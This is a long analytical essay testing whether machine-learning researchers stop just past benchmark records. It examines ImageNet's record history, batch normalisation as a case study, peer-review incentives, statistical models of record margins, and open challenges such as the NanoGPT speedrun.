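After the last contest in 2017, the record moved to a different measure. *The Current State of the Art in Deep Learning for Image Classification*, by Byerly, Kalganova and Ott, reviews the forty best results on the leaderboard site Papers with Code as of about 2021. The site ranked systems by top-1 accuracy, which allows only one guess per image, on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels researchers have. Teams could train on any number of additional images. These results can't form a single series with the contest's top-5 errors, because the measure, the test images and the rules on training data all changed.

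In 2019 a network called EfficientNet held the record with 84.4% top-1 accuracy. Two years later CoAtNet led with 90.88%, which brought the top-1 error down from 15.6% to 9.1%, a relative reduction of 42%. The contest's top-5 error had once fallen by about two thirds over a similar length of time, so progress was slower than in the contest's best years even in relative terms. AI Impacts also concluded in 2020, on its page about human performance, that accuracy was still rising but more slowly than before.

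A good part of the later improvement came from systems with far more training data. CoAtNet used three billion additional pictures from a private Google collection, and one training run took the equivalent of a single processor core working for about 20,000 days. VOLO, the best network trained without additional pictures, ranked 26th with 87.1%. It reduced EfficientNet's error by 17%, less than half of CoAtNet's reduction. With a public set of 14 million additional pictures, the best result was 87.7%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, because CoAtNet was also about eight times the size of VOLO. They do show that the leaderboard's curve combines the effects of better methods and bigger budgets. The contest had partly separated these effects by ranking systems trained only on the provided pictures separately.

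The gaps near the top were small. The four best results were 90.88%, 90.45%, 90.45% and 90.35%. They came from three groups that used the same company's data and whose papers all appeared in June 2021. CoAtNet led by 0.43 points, or about 215 pictures, a 4.5% relative reduction in error.

The record appears to have been nearly flat recently. *ImageNet-1K*, a page on another leaderboard site, Codesota, labels the benchmark saturated in a copy from February 2026 and reports no meaningful movement in the record for more than two years. The site lists only 47 results, so it may have missed some. A flat record on an old benchmark is also weak evidence about the field, since researchers may have lost interest in the test or come close to the lowest error rate its labels allow.

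### Contest results or papers?

The same fall in error looks smoother when the chart includes papers as well as contest results. Between August 2014 and December 2015, the contest shows one reduction of 46%. With papers included, this becomes five smaller reductions, the largest of which is 22%. After ResNet, an ensemble that combined residual networks with Google's Inception design reached 3.08% error on the test images in February 2016. That result splits the contest winner's 16% reduction that September into a 14% reduction from a paper and a 3% reduction from the contest.

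This extra smoothness comes from more frequent measurement, which divides any fall in error into smaller steps, regardless of why researchers stopped when they did. A yearly contest also leaves out what happened between its dates, so a single drop on its curve may represent one big advance or several smaller ones.

The papers' steps were smaller than the contest's but less even in relative terms. Their reductions between the two contests ranged from 2% to 22%, a factor of nine, compared with a factor of five over all eight contests. The contest's drops varied more in absolute size, however. The papers' timing was also irregular. Five months passed before the first new record, two more came in February, and none came after May until December.

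Greenblatt found the ImageNet curve especially smooth in the seven years before his post, roughly from late 2014 to late 2021. He was right in percentage points, but by late 2014 the top-5 error was already below 7%, so a drop as large as AlexNet's was no longer possible. In relative terms, the period began with one of the steepest falls in the contest's history. The stop-at-threshold effect requires narrow margins where wide ones were possible, and there were only two narrow margins between the 2014 and 2015 contests. These came from the discredited Deep Image result and from batch normalisation, the only case Greenblatt based his argument on.

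## Was batch normalisation a case of stopping at the record?

*Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives one worked example, *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015). The example holds only if the method could have reached an error well below the published 4.82%, and if Ioffe and Szegedy stopped there because they had beaten the record of 4.94%. Both claims can be checked against the experiments in *Batch Normalization*, the paper's successive versions and the two authors' later work.

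### How the method works

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and passes the results on. Training changes the weights in every layer at once, so each layer has to learn from inputs that keep shifting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and said it slowed training by forcing engineers to adjust the weights in small steps and choose their starting values carefully.

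Batch normalisation keeps these numbers on a standard scale. A network trains on small groups of images known as mini-batches, which in this case held 32 images each. Take one activation, meaning one of the numbers inside the network, and write x₁ to xₘ for its values on the m images of a mini-batch. The method first finds their mean μ and variance σ²:

μ = (1/m) × Σᵢ xᵢ

σ² = (1/m) × Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²

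It then normalises each value and applies a scale γ and a shift β:

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γ × x̂ᵢ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights. For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, so they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If γ is 2 and β is 1, the next step turns these into −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68.

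The scale γ and shift β let the network undo the normalisation where that works better. Setting γ to √(σ² + ε) and β to μ restores the original values. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blog post with a viewer's notes on a talk Ioffe gave ten years later, reports that he gave this reason for including the scale and shift. After training, the network may have to classify a single image, so it uses averages of the mean and variance collected during training.

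Normalisation also makes larger training steps safer. If every weight leading into a layer grows by some factor, the mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, so the normalised output stays the same. The gradient, which determines how far training moves each weight, shrinks by that factor. Large weights therefore change more slowly, and a high learning rate is less likely to make the numbers grow out of control.

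### Much faster training, somewhat better scores

Ioffe and Szegedy ran their main experiments on a new variant of Inception, the network design behind the 2014 contest winner GoogLeNet. They measured top-1 accuracy on the validation images, using one view of each.

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception without normalisation | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
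| Normalisation added, nothing else changed | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Further changes, learning rate 5 times higher | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Further changes, learning rate 30 times higher | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The further changes took advantage of faster, more stable training. The authors removed dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise the images, and weakened another safeguard against memorising. They lowered the learning rate six times faster as training went on, distorted the training images less, and shuffled them more thoroughly. Without normalisation, raising the learning rate fivefold made the network's parameters too large for the computer to represent.

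Most of the benefit was speed. Normalisation alone cut the number of training steps by 57% but raised the best accuracy by only half a point. The best network was 2.6 points more accurate than the original, and the paper credited about one point of improvement to better shuffling. It argued that shuffling should especially help a batch-normalised network, because each image then appears in a different mini-batch every time. But some of the gain from shuffling might have been possible without batch normalisation.

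To compete for the record, Ioffe and Szegedy averaged the network's predictions over 144 crops, or cut-outs, of each image. This lowered the top-5 validation error of a single network from 7.82% to 5.82%. An ensemble of six variants of the network with the highest learning rate then reached 4.9% on the validation images and 4.82% on the test images.

Each of the six networks reached its best accuracy after about 6 million steps. Together they needed about 36 million, not much more than the 31 million for one network without normalisation. Part of the advance was therefore shorter training, which is where Alexander's essay on control systems suggests looking for an effect missing from the trend.

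### Which record were they trying to beat?

Greenblatt measures from the standing record, which a Microsoft team had set with its PReLU-nets. But that team posted its paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, on 6 February 2015, only five days before the date on the first version of the batch normalisation paper.

A forum comment from the time quotes an early version of the batch normalisation paper, in which Ioffe and Szegedy name only Baidu's Deep Image, then at 5.98%, as the best result so far. They already report their own 4.82% and stress that they beat Deep Image with a fifteenth of the parameters and lower-resolution images. In the version of 2 March, they add the Microsoft result of 4.94%. Their own result is still 4.82% there and in the version published in conference proceedings that July.

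The size of the improvement depends on which earlier result it is measured from.

| Earlier result | Top-5 error | Fall to 4.82%, in points | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, August 2014 | 6.67% | 1.85 | 28% |
| Deep Image, January 2015 | 5.98% | 1.16 | 19% |
| PReLU-nets, February 2015 | 4.94% | 0.12 | 2% |

The authors are very unlikely to have stopped at 4.82% because it was just below 4.94%. If they had known the Microsoft result while finishing their experiments, they would presumably have named it in the early version. They also had little time to respond with new networks. According to *BatchNorm ten years on*, training an Inception network took Google about a month then. At 31 million steps a month, a network that needs 6 million steps takes about six days. Combining networks they had already trained would have been quicker, but nothing in the early text suggests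 that they were reacting to the Microsoft team.

The researchers also kept going after they passed the record they named. A single batch-normalised network had an error of 5.82% on the validation images, already slightly better than the whole Deep Image ensemble at 5.98%. A paper with that result would have had a margin of 0.16 points, the sort of narrow win that the stop-at-threshold effect predicts. Instead, they built an ensemble and lowered the error by another 0.9 points.

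Averaging several networks was easy by 2015, and the GoogLeNet team had averaged seven, so Greenblatt's exception for easy wins might apply. But if Ioffe and Szegedy went on because the win was easy, his main example of the effect is an example of the exception.

The batch normalisation paper's claim to have set a new state of the art "by a healthy margin" also makes more sense with the older record in mind. The table it cites lists GoogLeNet and Deep Image but not PReLU-nets. The phrase fits a margin of more than a point over Deep Image, but not one of 0.12 points over PReLU-nets, which is 120 images out of 100,000. If the two systems made their mistakes independently, chance alone would typically move the gap between them by about 0.1 points.

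A weaker version of Greenblatt's reading may still be right. When the authors learned of the 4.94%, they were still ahead, so they added the citation and left their result alone. If their error had been 5.0%, they might have tried to lower it further. Holding the record may have given them one less reason to continue in the spring of 2015. It does not explain the small margin, which arose because the Microsoft team published first.

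### Was human accuracy a second threshold?

The authors might also have wanted to beat the human annotator's error of 5.1%, which lay between the Deep Image record and the results of both new papers. The Microsoft team put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its paper's title. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote in their abstract that they had exceeded the accuracy of human raters.

Microsoft and Google each had a single network that beat the Deep Image ensemble, with errors of 5.71% and 5.82% respectively, but not the human annotator's 5.1%. Each team then used an ensemble to beat the annotator, and published with an error less than 0.3 points below 5.1%. The Microsoft team wrote that it expected to do better with "fewer stronger models", but published *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* without waiting for them. That remark is more direct evidence of stopping early than anything in the batch normalisation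 paper, although it doesn't establish that human accuracy was the reason.

A rough calculation counts against the idea that the batch normalisation work stopped because it had beaten the human error rate of 5.1%. It assumes that averaging k networks leaves 1/k of the error that averaging could remove. Given errors of 5.82% for one network and 4.9% for six, three networks would have reached about 5.08% and four about 4.99%. A team that wanted only to beat 5.1% could have stopped at three, or at four to be safe. The calculation also suggests that adding more networks of this kind would never have brought the error below about 4.7%. Six networks had therefore achieved most of what averaging could, and any large further improvement had to come from better networks.

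The human figure was also easier to beat than the best possible human performance. The annotator behind it thought that about 3% error was an optimistic estimate of what a person could achieve without careless mistakes. Both teams published in February 2015 with results still nearly two points short of that.

The team could just as easily have stopped because of a deadline. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in early July, and such conferences close submissions months in advance. A team that has to submit on a fixed day stops at whatever score it has reached. Competition could also have hurried the team, because two rival companies had already announced records that year.

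The authors' recollections don't settle the question. In July 2025, ICML gave the paper its Test of Time award, which honours influential work from ten years earlier. The award talk was subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected" (ICML's *Batch Normalization*, 2025). A viewer's notes on the talk, in *BatchNorm ten years on*, cover the month-long training runs, the reasons for the scale and shift, and the later dispute about why the method works, but don't mention the ImageNet record or the decision to stop.

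### How much improvement was left?

Near the end of their paper, Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that they had "not explored the full range of possibilities" of batch normalisation. They then listed two: recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text, and adapting a trained network to new kinds of data. They also hoped that more theoretical work would lead to further improvements. They did not say that they expected more tuning to lower the ImageNet error, so the remark should not be read as an admission that they had stopped early.

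In December 2015, both men were among the five researchers who introduced a new network, Inception-v3. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 test error of 3.58% for an ensemble of four. ReCeption, the runner-up in that year's contest, had the same error, so it was presumably the same system. The error of batch-normalised Inception networks had fallen by 1.24 points, or 26%, in ten months.

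That improvement did not come from more tuning alone, because the team also changed the network. If it had, Greenblatt would be right that the February result was far below the score the method could reach. Szegedy and colleagues list the top-1 error of a single network after each change and the number of arithmetic operations it needs to classify an image.

| Change, added to those above it | Top-1 error | Fall in points | Operations per image |
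|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalised Inception, February 2015 | 25.2% | – | 2.0 billion |
| Larger, redesigned network | 23.4% | 1.8 | 3.8 billion |
| Different training algorithm | 23.1% | 0.3 | 3.8 billion |
| Label smoothing | 22.8% | 0.3 | 3.8 billion |
| First layer split into smaller ones | 21.6% | 1.2 | 4.8 billion |
| Normalisation in a side branch | 21.2% | 0.4 | 4.8 billion |

Three of the four points came from the two changes that also increased computation. Label smoothing, a new technique that trains a network to be slightly less certain of the official labels, added another 0.3 points. Only the new training algorithm and the extra normalisation, worth 0.7 points together, resemble the refinements that the authors might have made in February if they had kept working on the same network.

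If the ensemble's top-5 error fell in the same proportions, those two refinements account for about 0.2 of the 1.24 points, and the February system would have reached about 4.6% with them instead of 4.82%. This estimate is crude because the value of each change can depend on the others and on the order in which the team made them. It suggests that stopping in February reduced the margin over Deep Image from about 1.4 points to 1.2. The margin over PReLU-nets would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.12, which is still a small step on the record curve.

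The case for early stopping is stronger if the attainable score includes what bigger networks could have reached. Szegedy and colleagues estimated that Inception-v3 needed a sixth as much computation as Microsoft's PReLU network. By that estimate, the February network needed only about a fourteenth as much computation per image as the PReLU network, for nearly the same accuracy. Google certainly had the resources to build a larger one.

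Enlarging an Inception network took care, however. Szegedy and colleagues point out that doubling the number of filters quadruples the computation, and that careless scaling can quickly destroy the design's efficiency. Most of their paper is about how to use additional computation well, for example by replacing one large filter with two smaller ones. They also wanted designs that could run on mobile phones or process huge numbers of images, which gave them a reason unrelated to records to keep the network small. Authors who care how much computation a network needs to run may stop short of the lowest possible error even if nobody else is competing.

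### How large was the advance?

Greenblatt calls batch normalisation a relatively large advance because removing it from the networks of 2021 would greatly harm their performance, even after retuning. This measures how much later networks depended on the method, which can differ greatly from how much it improved the attainable score in February 2015. Once engineers have a reliable way to stabilise training, they choose depths, learning rates and other settings that need it, so removing it later also makes those settings work less well.

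ResNet is a clear case. Joanne writes in *A Theory in Flux Yet Still Legendary*, a post on a forum about peer review, that ResNets could grow to hundreds of layers largely because their designers put batch normalisation in every residual block. Removing it from such a network would be disastrous, but nobody had one when the method first appeared.

The best way to measure how much batch normalisation improved accuracy at the time is to compare networks that are otherwise the same. Szegedy and colleagues report that adding it to GoogLeNet lowered top-1 error from 29% to 26.8% with the same amount of computation per image, a relative reduction of 8%. In the original experiments, adding it and changing nothing else lowered the error from 27.8% to 27.3%, a relative reduction of 2%. For a record error near 5%, relative reductions of that size would be between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. The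 method on its own therefore improved accuracy modestly, and a small record margin would not have been surprising even if the researchers had lowered the error as far as they could.

The advance in training speed was much larger. With the further changes, the network needed about one fourteenth as many steps to match the old accuracy. Ioffe reports a similar speed-up in *BatchNorm ten years on*, where training time fell from thirty days to fifteen with normalisation, and then to three with higher learning rates. ImageNet's error rate does not measure training time, so most of this gain could appear on the record curve only when researchers used the time they saved to build more accurate networks.

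In the stopping model, faster training should also make record margins wider, because each further improvement takes less work. The wide margin over Deep Image fits this prediction, but one case can't confirm it.

Later research has changed the explanation of why batch normalisation works more than it has changed the method's reputation. As Joanne summarises it, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT found in 2018 that normalisation still sped up training when they deliberately added noise after it. That noise should have brought back the shifting inputs that, according to the original paper, slowed training. They concluded that the method instead speeds up training by smoothing the relationship between a network's weights and its error, which makes each training step more predictable. In 2022, Balestriero and Baraniuk proposed that the method works partly by giving the network a good starting point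 adapted to its data.

These findings matter to Greenblatt's test because researchers who understand a benefit may be able to get it another way. Batch normalisation takes extra memory, makes a network behave differently in training and in use, and makes the result for one image depend on the others in its mini-batch. These drawbacks led some researchers to identify each of its benefits and try to reproduce them without any normalisation. By 2021, they had built networks without it that were about as accurate on ImageNet as the best batch-normalised ones. Greenblatt's claim that removing batch normalisation would do great harm may hold for an existing design with new settings, but not if engineers can redesign the network.

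The substitutes took about six years to arrive, so they don't make the original invention less important. In the meantime, much of its effect on the record came through other people's papers. Both leading teams in the December 2015 contest used batch normalisation, in ResNet and Inception-v3, but that year's drop on the record curve is labelled ResNet.

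## Do record-breakers tend to stop just past the record?

Batch normalisation is a single case, and its small record margin came mainly from a rival team's timing, so evidence of a general habit has to come from elsewhere. The stopping model applies only if machine-learning researchers gain a lot from passing the record and little from passing it by more, so one kind of evidence is what they gain from each. Another is the size of the margins, which researchers have collected for hundreds of benchmarks and several open contests.

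### What reviewers ask for

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteer reviewers score each submission. The 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), accepted 21% of the 4,559 papers sent to it directly for the main programme and another 18% for a secondary series, according to *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023). Researchers want these places, and a reviewer who insists on a record can make acceptance depend on setting one.

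Several researchers have complained about such reviewers. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, argue that reviewers have a poorly defined task and must compare very different kinds of papers. They list failure to beat the state of the art among the bad reasons for rejecting a paper. It is a tempting reason because comparing two numbers is easier than making a difficult judgement. *Throwback Thursday*, a post on machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel's blog, describes reviewers who have far too many papers for the time available and fall back on asking whether a method sets a record. According to The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, people often treat a record as proof of a valid contribution and the lack of a record as evidence that there is no such contribution. Mitch Gordon wrote on his blog, mitchgordon.me (2021), that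 many researchers present their work as a record-setting paper to improve its chances, even when it would be better as a scientific study.

Conference organisers have tried to change the habit. *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020), written for another large NLP conference, noted that some reviewers had given low scores to any system that fell short of the record. It advised against accepting or rejecting a paper solely on whether its results were better. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the main NLP conferences, now lists criticising a paper for not setting a record among common reviewing problems. Its guidelines call record results "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", since a paper may improve efficiency, interpretability or fairness instead. Under the guidelines, reviewers should not mark down a paper for lacking a record it never claimed.

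It is harder to establish how often reviewers still do this. At ACL 2023, authors could flag reviews they considered faulty, and they flagged 12.9% of about 12,600 reviews. They flagged 678 reviews, or 5.4% of the total, for relying on shortcuts such as "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" or "not SOTA" (state of the art). Rogers and colleagues don't break down this figure by shortcut, so complaints about records could account for a small part of it or most of it. They also note that many of the flagged issues may not have been fully justified.

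Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, drew on 684 reviews that ACL Rolling Review had collected for 476 papers. A language model picked out passages that might dismiss a paper too easily, and people with reviewing experience sorted 500 of these by type. The most common fault was demanding extra experiments without a proper reason, followed by unsupported complaints about novelty and complaints about language errors. Criticizing a paper for not setting a record was not among the top three.

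Neither count measures how much the demand for records shapes research. Authors who believe they need a record may not submit a paper without one, which would leave reviewers few such papers to reject. The reviews in the LazyReview sample also date from 2022, after the guidelines had begun to warn against the shortcut. All this evidence comes from NLP, and reviewers may behave differently in computer vision, the field ImageNet belongs to. The evidence supports the claim that passing the record brings a reward, or at least that authors believe it does, but it doesn't show how large the reward is.

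Even if the guidelines work, they should not widen record margins, because in the stopping model the reward for passing the record affects only teams that are still behind it.

### Does a wide win earn more?

Some evidence suggests that reviewers care about the size of a win. In one review passage that Purkayastha and colleagues print, the reviewer granted that a method improved results but called it "rather incremental". In another, the reviewer found no significant improvement, because the results with and without the method overlapped after allowing for their variance. Reviewers like these give little credit for a very narrow win, so a team may have to beat the record by a larger margin to get its paper accepted.

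ACL 2023 asked reviewers to score papers separately for soundness and excitement, and the organisers hoped to reserve the main programme for the most exciting papers. A wider margin over the previous record presumably raises the excitement score. It should also bring more attention and citations after publication, because rivals who want the next record will probably have to adopt the method.

Authors behave as if the size of an improvement matters. For example, the PReLU-nets team measured its improvement against the last contest winner instead of the standing record, which made the improvement look larger without further work.

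Citation counts could show how much a wide margin helps a paper, but only by comparing papers with similar ideas and different margins, which are hard to find. ResNet won by a wide margin and became famous, but it also gave other researchers a design they could use. Batch normalisation beat the record by a tiny margin and still won an award for its influence, and another half a point would probably have made little difference to its reputation.

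The demand for extra experiments gives a team a reason to stop raising its benchmark score soon after it passes the record. A team that expects this demand will do better to test its method on a second dataset than to spend the same weeks on another tenth of a point, so its score on the original benchmark stays where it was.

### Margins on 435 benchmarks

For *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected results from Papers with Code up to November 2021 and kept benchmarks with a score between 0% and 100%. This gave them 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, an average of fewer than four per benchmark, with 13 in the longest series.

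They built their model to forecast records, but it also describes how margins change over a benchmark's life. It measures an error rate R by its log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), and the margin m of a new record is the fall in this number. When errors are low, m is close to the relative reduction. A fall from 5% to 4% gives a margin of 0.23, and the batch normalisation record, from 4.94% to 4.82%, gives 0.026. The model is

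log m = α + β × log t + ε,

where t is 1 for the first improvement on a benchmark, 2 for the second, and so on. The number α sets the general size of margins on that benchmark, β sets how fast they shrink, and ε is random variation.

Across the benchmarks with at least three improvements, the average α was −1.545 and the average β was −0.573. The typical margin is therefore about 0.21 for the first improvement and 0.057 for the tenth, roughly a quarter as large. If a system had an error of 20%, a typical first improvement would lower it to 16.8%, and a typical tenth improvement only to 19.1%.

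Individual margins vary widely around this trend. The random part has a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so 95% of margins should fall between about one seventh of the typical size and seven times that size. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that about one in fifty improvements should have a margin ten times larger than recent ones.

By this standard, batch normalisation's margin of 0.026 was small but unremarkable. Among the ImageNet records described earlier, it was the seventh improvement after the 2010 contest, and the typical seventh margin is 0.07. If ImageNet behaved like an average benchmark, about one in five records at that stage would have a margin that small or smaller. The model gives no reason to think something unusual held the result down.

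Shrinking margins are consistent with the stop-at-threshold effect, but they would also appear if a field made its easiest improvements first. Bunching, an excess of margins just above zero, would be better evidence. The model can't show bunching because it assumes that the logarithm of the margin follows a bell curve, which means many small margins and a long tail of large ones. With the fitted spread, the most common margin on a benchmark is only about a third of the median. The assumption therefore implies many narrow wins, whether or not teams stopped just past the record. Erdil and Sevilla also studied only improvements, so their data contain no results that fell short of the record.

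The paper's other dataset covers 1,731 world records in 25 categories of video-game speedrunning, in which players try to finish a game in the shortest possible time. In the fitted model, the typical improvement is about 8% for the first new record, 1% for the tenth and 0.2% for the fiftieth. A player in the middle of a record run has every reason to finish as fast as possible, because any seconds saved count immediately. Players may stop practising once they hold a record, much as a research team may stop early, but they don't choose the margin of the run that set it. So margins can be narrow and shrink even when competitors go as fast as they can.

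### Records in open challenges

Contests with a public history let us examine individual improvements more closely. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, studied challenges in which anyone can submit an improved solution to a shared problem, sometimes with help from AI agents. A submission that beats the best score usually becomes the version everyone else builds on.

Three of the challenges have a usable series of steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. On better.codes, contributors prove that a cryptographic technique has at least a certain number of bits of security, and a program checks each proof. Quantum Safe Bitcoin (QSB) is a contest to speed up a defence against attacks by quantum computers. The QSB figures cover one of its two tracks.

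| Challenge | Steps | Median step | Smallest steps | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | 91 | 1.2% | 32 under 1% | No documented rule |
| better.codes | 80 | 0.02 bits | 39 of 0.01 bits | At the organisers' discretion |
| QSB | 41 | 1.35% | 10 under 1% | Prizes for total improvement, plus a raffle |

Most steps were small in all three. On better.codes, nearly half were the smallest amount the website displays, and one solver made five of these in a row.

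Although these records include many narrow wins, most of the improvement came from large steps, and the jumps are still clear in the record curves. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 40 seconds in August 2026. If all 91 steps had been of the median size, it would have fallen only to about 15 minutes. Six steps each cut the time by more than 20%, and five of them were among the first twelve records. In proportional terms, the first ten steps account for 43% of the improvement and the last 41 for 27%. On better.codes, the 39 smallest steps add up to 0.39 bits, less than 3% of a total gain of about 15 bits. QSB's fifth step, on its second day, raised the best speed by 159%.

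The timing also suggests a simpler reason for the small steps, which is that later entrants have less to find once somebody has made the obvious improvements. QSB's organisers observed that early entrants could make very large gains "simply by being first". Open challenges also encourage people to submit quickly, since someone else may claim the next improvement first.

One episode resembles the run of records in the stopping model. In October 2024, a new training algorithm called Muon cut the NanoGPT time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Eleven later records changed Muon again, and ten of these were credited to different names. Muon thus played a part in later records, as it would have if the first team had stopped early. But the first Muon record beat the old time by a wide margin, 21%, and Zanolini and Le warn that the later changes did not necessarily depend on it.

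In 36 of the 92 NanoGPT records, other contributors combined two or more distinct changes instead of splitting their progress into small pieces. Some could perhaps have claimed a separate record for each change, although Zanolini and Le did not test whether the changes would have worked alone.

Their most important caution is that the public records show who improved the score, when and by how much, but not how much effort a step took or what anyone intended. In the case of the five consecutive steps of 0.01 bits, the solver might already have had a gain of 0.05 bits and released it in pieces. This would be easy on better.codes, because anyone who can prove a strong bound can also submit a weaker one. The solver might also have found each improvement separately and submitted it immediately, or stopped after every success and returned later for more. Only the last of these is the stop-at-threshold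 effect, but the leaderboard would look the same in all three cases.

### When the payment rule is known

A payment rule can at least show whether small steps were worth making. Zanolini and Le analyse a rule that pays a fixed bonus for each accepted step plus a price for each unit of progress. This has the same form as the reward in the stopping model, F + b × m. In their example, the bonus is $50 and the price is $100 a unit. A single step of five units earns $550, but the same progress earns $600 in two steps and $1,000 in ten. They prefer a rule that pays only for progress, so that five steps of 0.01 bits earn as much as one of 0.05.

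Academic publishing resembles the bonus rule because each accepted paper adds to a researcher's publication record. But a second paper takes months of writing and review, and a rival may publish in the meantime. In an open challenge, a solver can split a gain into several submissions with little extra work. Splitting is therefore more plausible there than in the literature, where stopping early is usually easier.

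The pole vault is the best-known sporting example. Sergey Bubka, the leading vaulter of the 1980s and early 1990s, raised the world record many times, often by a single centimetre, and reportedly earned a bonus for each record. If he could already have cleared a higher bar, he was splitting one improvement into several records. Pole vaulting makes this unusually easy because the official result is the height of the bar. A vaulter who clears a record height by ten centimetres gets no credit for the extra height and can use it to set another record at a later meeting. On a benchmark, every additional correct answer raises the score, so a team can split an improvement only by holding back a better system or not building it.

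The Netflix Prize had a single large threshold, but it is not a case of either stopping or splitting. Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations and showed the competitors' scores on a public leaderboard. As Zanolini and Le recount, two teams passed the target and tied, so the prize went to the team that had submitted its entry twenty minutes earlier. Both teams finished just past the target, but the losing team needed only a slightly better score to win the whole prize, so it had every reason to go on if it could. The contest does show how hard people will work to reach a threshold. The winners had merged with two rival groups over the previous two years.

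Of QSB's $20,000 in prize money, $6,000 went to a raffle shared equally by everyone who had improved the best score by at least 3%. The rest went to the solvers with the three largest total improvements in each of two periods. Solvers gained nothing by splitting one step into two under the same name. Yet half of the steps were 1.35% or smaller, so small steps were common even where the rule did not reward them.

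The rule rewarded solvers for entering under false names. When Zanolini and Le applied it to the public record, they found that the winner of the second period on this track could have earned $9,600 instead of $6,000 by entering as two people. They do not claim that anyone did so. QSB also gave solvers a reason to stop at 3%, because anyone with a raffle share and no hope of a top-three place earned nothing more by continuing. A cluster of solvers with totals just above 3% would be better evidence of stopping than the size of single steps.

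### The missing test

Economists often look for clusters of results around a threshold. For benchmarks, they would take every project that aimed at a record, subtract the record from its final score, and count the projects at each distance. If nobody reacted to the record, the counts would change gradually from just short of it to just past it. A sudden rise at zero would show that researchers care about the record.

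A cluster of results just past the record wouldn't show that teams stop early. A team slightly behind the record may keep working until it passes, which also moves projects from just below the record to just above it. Stopping hides part of an advance only when a team is already past the record and could go further. The invented figures below compare the two behaviours for 60 projects that end no more than 0.2 points short of the record.

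| Behaviour | Up to 0.2 points short | Up to 0.2 ahead | 0.2 to 0.4 ahead | More than 0.4 ahead | Narrow wins as share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts to the record | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 50% |
| Teams just short keep working | 5 | 35 | 12 | 8 | 64% |
| Teams ahead stop early | 20 | 32 | 5 | 3 | 80% |

Both reactions produce a cluster of narrow wins. When teams just short of the record keep working, some near-misses become narrow wins and the number of wider wins stays at 20. When teams ahead of the record stop early, the number of wider wins falls to eight and the near-misses remain. To tell the two reactions apart, a researcher needs the results that fell short of the record as well as those that beat it.

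Near-misses are mostly missing from the published literature. A team that falls just short of the record may not write a paper, or may write one about speed or simplicity instead, and its score won't appear on the record curve. The curve would therefore show no results below the previous record even if the record had no effect on when teams stopped. That leaves only the share of wins that are narrow as evidence. A share of 80% would be suspicious if 50% were normal, but nobody knows what the share would be if every team worked to the limit of its method.

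Even the results past the record are hard to interpret. Margins shrink as a benchmark ages, so combining early and late records puts many small margins next to a few large ones. A fair test would compare each margin with the usual margin at that stage of the benchmark. A coarse scale can also make margins cluster, as on better.codes, which displays no step smaller than 0.01 bits.

Chance also produces narrow wins. Zanolini and Le took a program that trains a small language model, renamed one variable, and compared the two versions 20 times, running each version once per comparison. The renamed version won 8 times, although the change could not have improved anything. On QSB, a single measurement varied by about 0.3%, and for a time any positive difference was enough for a new record. Under these conditions, chance will produce narrow records even if no team stops early.

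Open challenges could supply some of the near-misses that are otherwise missing, because their work is more public than a research group's. The NanoGPT speedrun has open proposals that have not yet become records, and its rules encourage contributors to build on them. But people usually time their runs before they propose anything, and have little reason to submit one they know is slower.

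## What else can make a record curve look smooth?

A record curve can rise in small steps even if every team improves its method as far as it can, because computing power may grow steadily or a field may make many minor discoveries. The scale of the chart can also make large gains near the top of a benchmark look small. In some fields, part of the climb comes from reported improvements that disappear in a fair comparison.

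### Many small advances

Greenblatt's companion post on smooth progress starts with systems that have many parts, such as aircraft. If engineers work on all the parts at once, good and bad luck on different parts roughly cancel out. He doubts that current AI has many parts worth improving one by one, since network designs are fairly uniform. But he thinks hardware, code and training settings might together improve smoothly. He also suggests that a field's knowledge may grow at a steady rate, though he considers this idea very difficult to test.

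Many small discoveries would also make a record curve look smooth. If a field makes n equal improvements a year on average, at random times, the yearly total typically varies by 1/√n of its average. That is 50% with four improvements a year and 10% with a hundred. A commenter on the post found this explanation the most convincing and added that researchers tend to find large discoveries early, partly because there are more ways to stumble on them. The NanoGPT speedrun fits this pattern, since most of its largest steps came early.

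Modern systems combine many inventions. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 used in pretraining (the main phase of training) for two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But combining many inventions smooths the record curve only if no single one matters far more than the others, and a list can't show whether that is true.

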